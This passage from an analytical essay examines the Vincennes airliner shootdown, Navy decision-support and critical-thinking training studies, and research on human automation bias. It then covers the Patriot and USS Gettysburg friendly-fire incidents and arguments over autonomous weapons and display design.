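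That last error is the one the Vincennes inquiry had struggled to explain. Morrison and colleagues class it as a failure of short-term memory and list it separately from the biases. They don't report how often it happened, or whether officers misremembered climbs as descents more often than the reverse. More false descents than false climbs for suspected attackers would point to expectation, while equal numbers would suggest ordinary forgetting. The tests do show that experienced crews can confuse climbing with descending in a simulator, where nobody's life is at risk.

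The researchers built a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It presented information the ship already had so that the officers had to remember less. The researchers chose not to have it filter the data or make the decision. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements whenever an officer selected it. On another, an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much like the label Admiral Crowe had wanted the Navy to consider.

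A panel called "basis for assessment" dealt more directly with expectation. The officer chose an assessment, such as threat or non-threat, and the panel listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, what was unknown and what he would have to assume. For example, an officer who judged an aircraft a threat might have to assume it was carrying a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The designers hoped that contrary evidence would be harder to overlook if it was always in view.

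Eight expert teams each completed two scenarios with an earlier version of the display and two without it, in varied order. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, but not in the late part. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They warned contacts and illuminated them with radar about as often as they did without the display, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

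The officers rated the evidence panel as helpful for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. But Morrison and colleagues do not report whether the teams made fewer such attacks, and they couldn't separate the effect of one panel from another. Officers spent more time on the panels showing altitude, track data and planned responses than on the evidence panel. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from making the numbers easier to read, which would help prevent ordinary slips as much as scenario fulfillment.

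Cheikes and colleagues tested the for-and-against idea by itself. Half of their participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from intelligence work in which the analyst uses a table to score each piece of evidence against every explanation. Among people without experience as analysts, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without the table and 0.19 with it, but those groups contained only five and seven people. Among experienced analysts, the table made no significant difference, and the correlation was slightly higher with it (0.30 compared with 0.18). These analysts were less biased to begin with, so there may have been less bias for the table to correct.

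### Training officers to doubt themselves

Another part of TADMUS tried to change how officers think. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) drew on interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which they had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. In one incident, an aircraft appeared at close range in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It headed for the ship without answering the radio and then began to circle.

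The tactical action officer suspected an attack and tried to explain the circling by supposing that the attacker's radar had failed. The captain thought the aircraft was American, had a broken radio, and was flying the triangle that signalled a return to the fleet. The triangle was poorly formed, so his explanation didn't fit perfectly either, but he thought an attacker would be unlikely to circle in plain view. He turned out to be right, though he had kept watching the aircraft and had weapons ready in case he was wrong.

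Cohen and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a four-step method. An officer builds a story around his assessment, tests it against what he has observed, evaluates the assumptions it needs, and plans for the possibility that it is false. To help with the testing, an instructor tells him that, according to an infallible crystal ball, his conclusion is wrong, and asks him to explain the evidence another way. Once he does, the instructor says that explanation is wrong too, and he must find another.

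Teaching officers to explain contrary evidence is risky, because Adelman's work suggests that people keep a first impression by explaining such evidence away. Cohen and colleagues try to guard against this by having the officer count the assumptions he has made and drop a story that needs too many. They also teach him to wait only if delay is safe enough, a mistake would be serious and the situation is unusual, and otherwise to act at once.

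Researchers ran two trials with simulated scenarios. In the first, 40 naval officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, 35 officers from several services trained over two weeks, with tests before and after but no control group. The researchers paused each scenario three times to ask questions.

| Measure | First trial: control / trained | Second trial: before / after |
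|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence found per pause | 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for that evidence | 0.40 / 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57 / 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments suggested | 3.3 / 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 / 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert, in the one scenario that improved | 43% / 77% | 60% / 81% |

The training clearly helped officers find evidence against an assessment, but its effect on their conclusions is less certain. In each trial, accuracy improved in one scenario and did not change in the other, and in the second trial the gain was significant at only one of the three pauses. Accuracy meant agreement with a single retired officer, who had also designed the scenarios. The second trial also had no control group, so practice with the simulator could explain some or all of its gains.

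In the first trial's more successful scenario, an aircraft might have been taking part in a rescue or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more inclined than trained officers to call it hostile. The training did not make officers less confident in either trial. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report the same result from an Army test.

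The questions prompted officers to look for conflicting evidence and gave them a pause to do it. The trials therefore show what officers could do when asked, but are weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted in the middle of a fight. The method also gives little protection against a false report that supports an officer's fears, because he may see no conflict to explain.

### Advice from a machine

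A machine's advice can enter the odds formula like any other cue. If the machine is right nine times in ten, for hostile and harmless aircraft alike, a classification of "hostile" should multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by nine. Following the advice is automation bias only when the operator gives it more weight than the machine's track record justifies. Selective adherence means giving advice more weight when it is welcome.

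Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated security task. After answering, participants received advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to trained crews who use one system every day.

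In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

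The participants deferred to the robot, giving up their own first judgment for its contrary advice. But they didn't know that the advice was random, and someone who is unsure of a fleeting memory has some reason to listen to a second observer. The experiments compared different robots with one another, not with a human adviser, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. The participants also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its random agreement was no evidence that they were right.

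Testing for selective adherence requires a different design, in which the experimenter varies whether the advice fits what people already believe. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments of this kind on civilian decisions. None found automation bias, as people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce that pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the participants more careful.

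An operator who expects an attack could therefore accept a machine's false warning or ignore its correct reassurance. He might accept a false warning because he defers to the machine or because the warning confirms his fears. Researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations by giving frightened people only false warnings. They would also need to give reassuring advice and see whether people ignored it.

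### A test for scenario fulfillment

None of these experiments directly tests the inquiry's diagnosis of the Tactical Information Coordinator. A suitable test would randomly assign trained operators to expect either a fighter or an airliner, then show both groups the same climbing aircraft while they handled a second task. The researchers would record each operator's spoken reports and eye movements to distinguish misreading the altitude from failing to look at it. If operators who expected a fighter more often reported a descent after looking at the correct altitude, that would be good evidence for scenario fulfillment. The test should also include descending aircraft, to see whether operators who expected an airliner mistakenly reported a climb.

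Researchers could do all of this in a simulator, but they could not make the operators believe that they were about to die. Real emergencies do involve that danger, but researchers can seldom take the same measurements during them. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include accident reports in their analysis, but found it very difficult to tell when pilots had noticed a problem, because the flight recorders had no video or eye tracking.

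## The case in debates on automation and autonomous weapons

Writers on military automation draw opposite lessons from the Vincennes case. Some use it to argue that people trust machines too much, and others that machines could make better decisions than people, who misread good data under stress. The case supports both readings because the crew made two different errors. They connected a military code on an IFF display with the wrong aircraft, and they reported that the aircraft was descending while the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

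### Did the crew trust the computer too much?

Singer's article *In the Loop* (2009), based on his book *Wired for War*, presents the shootdown as a case of deference to a computer. In his account, Aegis displayed the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and therefore an "Assumed Enemy". The crew had hard data showing that it was not a fighter, but they "trusted what the computer was telling them more", and none of the 18 people in the command crew would challenge the computer.

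The US Department of Defense report contradicts most of this. The "assumed enemy" and F-14 labels both came from operators, and one officer did suggest to Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Singer also writes that the ship could fire without asking more senior officers, but Rogers had asked for permission and received it.

The computer that Singer thinks the crew trusted also supplied the hard data he thinks they ignored. Its main record correctly showed the aircraft's transponder code and its climb, which is why Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

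Automation bias fits the false code better, but even there a person made the link between the reply and the airliner.

### Decisions made by the designers

The question of blame mattered to the Navy because it relied on Aegis to defend its 14 carrier groups. When the finding of human error leaked in 1988, Time reported that some people in Washington suspected an attempt to protect the system from criticism. That was speculation, and the tapes showed that the system's data were accurate, though accurate data can still be hard to use.

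Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the problem to the way the Navy bought its software. Matt Jaffe worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built it, and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. The finished display had no such indicator, so operators had to compare readings over time and work out the change themselves. Jaffe says the Navy discussed the software specification with the designers in a single meeting of a few hours.

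Ding also criticizes the tests because threats on the ranges came only from a predictable area, and crews knew something was about to happen when aircraft left the range. Crews could therefore work out the direction, timing and type of an attack beforehand. The tests probably gave them more practice at confirming an expected attack than at recognizing a harmless aircraft.

Ding thinks later studies have undermined the scenario-fulfillment account by attributing the crew's mistakes to information overload and unwieldy displays instead of "collective bias". But Fogarty had applied the term "scenario fulfillment" to one man, and his diagnosis is compatible with a poor display, because a missing climb indicator makes a false altitude harder to catch, whatever caused it.

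### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq offers a much clearer example of people trusting a machine's wrong answer. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile. The battery was in automatic mode, which according to Breaking Defense (2017) meant that it would fire unless a human overrode it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and let the engagement go ahead, and the missile killed both men in the aircraft. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* says the people supervising the battery "deferred to the machine's analysis".

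The Patriot crew made nearly the opposite error to the Vincennes crew, although Singer calls the two cases much the same scenario. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew replaced a correct altitude with a wrong one.

Calling the Patriot crew biased may be too harsh. Whether they trusted the system too much depends on what they knew of its record, and the Army had not told them all of it. Ding reports that tests had shown a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. The system's trouble with IFF was better known because it had appeared in exercises.

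After the Tornado's loss, the Army took its Patriots off automatic fire. A battery still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing the pilot. Patriot radars close together could generate a false missile track when they followed the same aircraft, and Ding links this fault to the F/A-18's loss. Returning the firing decision to operators was little help if their screens showed a false missile.

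### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier's strike group. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

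Soon afterwards, an analyst named Wills compared the Gettysburg incident with the Vincennes for the American Homefront Project (2025). He concluded that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". This turned out to describe what happened on the Gettysburg fairly well, but it is a poor description of the altitude error on the Vincennes in 1988, when the consoles showed the correct altitude.

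The Navy released its inquiry in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes many of its findings. The cruiser's IFF and the data link that shared aircraft positions had both been failing intermittently. The crew on watch did not know the IFF was not working. They had also reduced their radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

A missing IFF reply is strong evidence against a friendly aircraft only if the equipment works. Suppose that a missile never sends a reply and that working equipment fails to get one from one friendly jet in a hundred. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 100. If a fault makes the equipment fail with half of all friendly jets, a missing reply only doubles those odds. A crew unaware of the fault could easily overestimate them by a factor of 50.

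Expectation may have contributed as well. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets for the first time only hours before, and Gettysburg's crew said the response came "earlier than expected". Admiral Crowe had accepted that Rogers acted reasonably, but the Gettysburg investigators found the captain's decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. It does not mention scenario fulfillment. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's first sign of serious trouble came when its military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on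 a supposed missile. A voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us", but no orders followed in the next few minutes.

### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

In *Counterpoint* (2015), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws the opposite lesson to Singer's. He thinks that autonomous weapons could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do, partly because they could avoid scenario fulfillment. He gives a fuller version of this argument in a chapter for UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.

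He starts from the psychological claim that people under stress distort or neglect information that contradicts their beliefs. The experiments on expectation provide much better evidence for neglect than for distortion.

In 2015 Arkin described scenario fulfillment as "a factor contributing to the downing" of the airliner by the Vincennes, without Fogarty's qualifier "may have". His 2017 wording, "believed partly contributing", is more tentative. Both times he cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's 1991 work on rules of engagement for this point, rather than the inquiry itself.

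His argument depends most on the claim that engineers can build robots without this weakness. The Vincennes record gives him some support, because a program reading the ship's own data would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. But such a program could still fail to correct a false identification, and he gives no test results showing that machines reliably correct such errors.

The research Arkin reviews in the UNODA chapter mostly concerns whether a robot's actions obey ethical or legal rules. His own design, the "ethical governor", blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. It also blocks an attack unless a human commander has obliged the robot to carry it out. If the weapon had already classified an airliner as an attacking fighter, an attack on it might pass both checks.

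Arkin adds that robots need not protect themselves, so they could hold their fire when a target's identity is uncertain. This is an advantage for an expendable robot, but an automated air defence system on a cruiser would still have to protect the people aboard.

He concludes only that autonomous weapons may outperform people in future. In 2015 he supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable, and he wanted to limit the weapons to specialized missions and to wars where they were unlikely to encounter civilians. The Strait of Hormuz in 1988 does not fit those limits well, because airliners crossed it every day.

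### Heller and the imaginary soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes a broader case from psychology in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls his fear.

Some of his evidence resembles the problem aboard Vincennes. In one set of experiments, students identified objects in pictures while holding either a gun or a ball, and those with the gun were more likely to see guns. He also discusses an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force general who investigated it cited confirmation bias. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model at the same location, and the drone's operators ignored signs that they had the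 wrong car.

Another study Heller cites shows that expectation can cause a wrong decision without distorting perception. Police officers in a simulation mistakenly shot Black suspects more often than white ones, but a suspect's race did not affect how well the officers distinguished guns from other objects. Instead, they needed less certainty before shooting a Black suspect. In the odds formula, this means they acted on lower odds, whereas scenario fulfillment would have changed the evidence.

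Heller treats the Vincennes as a case of confirmation bias. He follows a 2005 work by Chien Wen Chia, who blamed the captain's early hypothesis that the aircraft was hostile. Fogarty, by contrast, was explaining one operator's false reports of altitude. And Rogers, the captain, held his fire at 20 miles even though he believed the aircraft was hostile.

The psychological research makes a strong case against assuming that human judgment is a safeguard. It does not show how often a machine would fail in the same conditions, so Heller's prediction that autonomous weapons will come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers is still unproven. He also insists that these weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people have programmed. That helps him answer critics who object to machines deciding to kill, but it creates a difficulty for Arkin, because the people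 who write the rules can build their own expectations into them.

### Expectations inside the machine

According to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for the Army, much of the Patriot missile system's software came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost every contact at that altitude would have been hostile, and missing one could have led to millions of deaths. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft, but Breaking Defense reports that its software "remained biased towards shooting". Neither Army leaders nor Patriot operators understood this bias.

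A simplified calculation shows why the setting matters. Suppose a radar track is ten times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. If missiles outnumber aircraft by 99 to 1, the track raises the odds of a missile to 990 to 1, but if aircraft outnumber missiles by 99 to 1, it raises them only to about 1 to 10. A program that assumed the upper atmosphere's ratio of missiles to aircraft would fire on friendly aircraft at lower altitudes, even with no stress and correct sensor readings.

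Orders and training data can have the same effect. If programmers had given an autonomous weapon the task force's rule that every track from Iran was an assumed enemy, it would have started with much the same bias as the crew. A classifier trained mainly on exercises full of attackers might also overestimate how common attackers are.

A machine could also anchor on an early hypothesis, giving its first classification too much influence over later ones. A program that multiplied the odds correctly would avoid this, but another might store a label and leave it in place, much as the F-14 tag stayed on Vincennes's screen. Engineers could check for anchoring with the kind of test that Adelman and Bresnick gave Patriot officers.

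Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) objects more generally that programmers cannot foresee every situation a weapon will face. It also argues that people can judge intentions from body language, facial expressions and tone of voice. Heller replies that such cues are irrelevant in remote warfare, and the Vincennes case supports him, since nobody aboard could see the aircraft or its pilot. The objection about unforeseen situations is stronger. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, yet the crew had to use them near a busy shared airfield.

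Taking people out of the decision also removes a possible check. A machine set to fire at 20 miles would have fired. Rogers waited, which gave his crew about two more minutes to discover the mistake, but they did not. The Patriot crews show that a person's presence is not enough, because an operator who has a minute to decide and no evidence except the machine's can do little more than accept its output.

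Finally, crews vary, and the men on Sides judged the same airliner correctly, but a software fault can cause the same error on every ship that runs the program. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem on Gettysburg "was not just a cruiser issue" and that it existed "across the board". A single software correction can also reach every ship. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

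### Policy for operators and displays

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, in the January 2023 version that Heller quotes, counts systems that can select and engage targets without further input as autonomous even if operators can override them. An override helps against a machine's wrong classification if the operator has enough time and a reason to doubt it. It does not help when the machine is right and the operator misreads its output, and it could even let him replace a correct classification with a wrong one.

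The same problem affects advice to give operators more control. A Defense Science Board task force recommended this for Patriot in 2005, after the friendly-fire incidents. On Vincennes, people already controlled the decision to fire, and one of them reported the false altitude.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concentrates on the interface. It finds that displays and controls contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends consistent designs that account for human factors, especially in systems likely to be upgraded. Crowe had reached a similar view in 1988 after visiting a mock-up of Aegis. He wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep looking from one screen to another.

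The measures that investigators have recommended, or that the Navy has taken, each address a different error:

| Error | Measure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An operator misreads a correct altitude | Show altitude and direction of climb on the large screens | Someone still has to look |
| An operator connects an IFF reply with the wrong aircraft | Make the range gate follow the selected track | A correctly matched reply may still be ambiguous |
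| A crew accepts a machine's wrong classification | Give operators more control over firing | They may have little time and no other evidence |
| A crew does not know that its IFF is failing | Correct the IFF software | The crew still needs a warning when something else fails |

Training could address several of these errors together. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy began 15 initiatives in its combat training organization. Fogarty had suggested more specifically in 1988 that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets. Crews would then have to recognize a harmless aircraft during an attack. If instructors also introduced false classifications and IFF failures without warning, crews would learn when to doubt the machine and one another.
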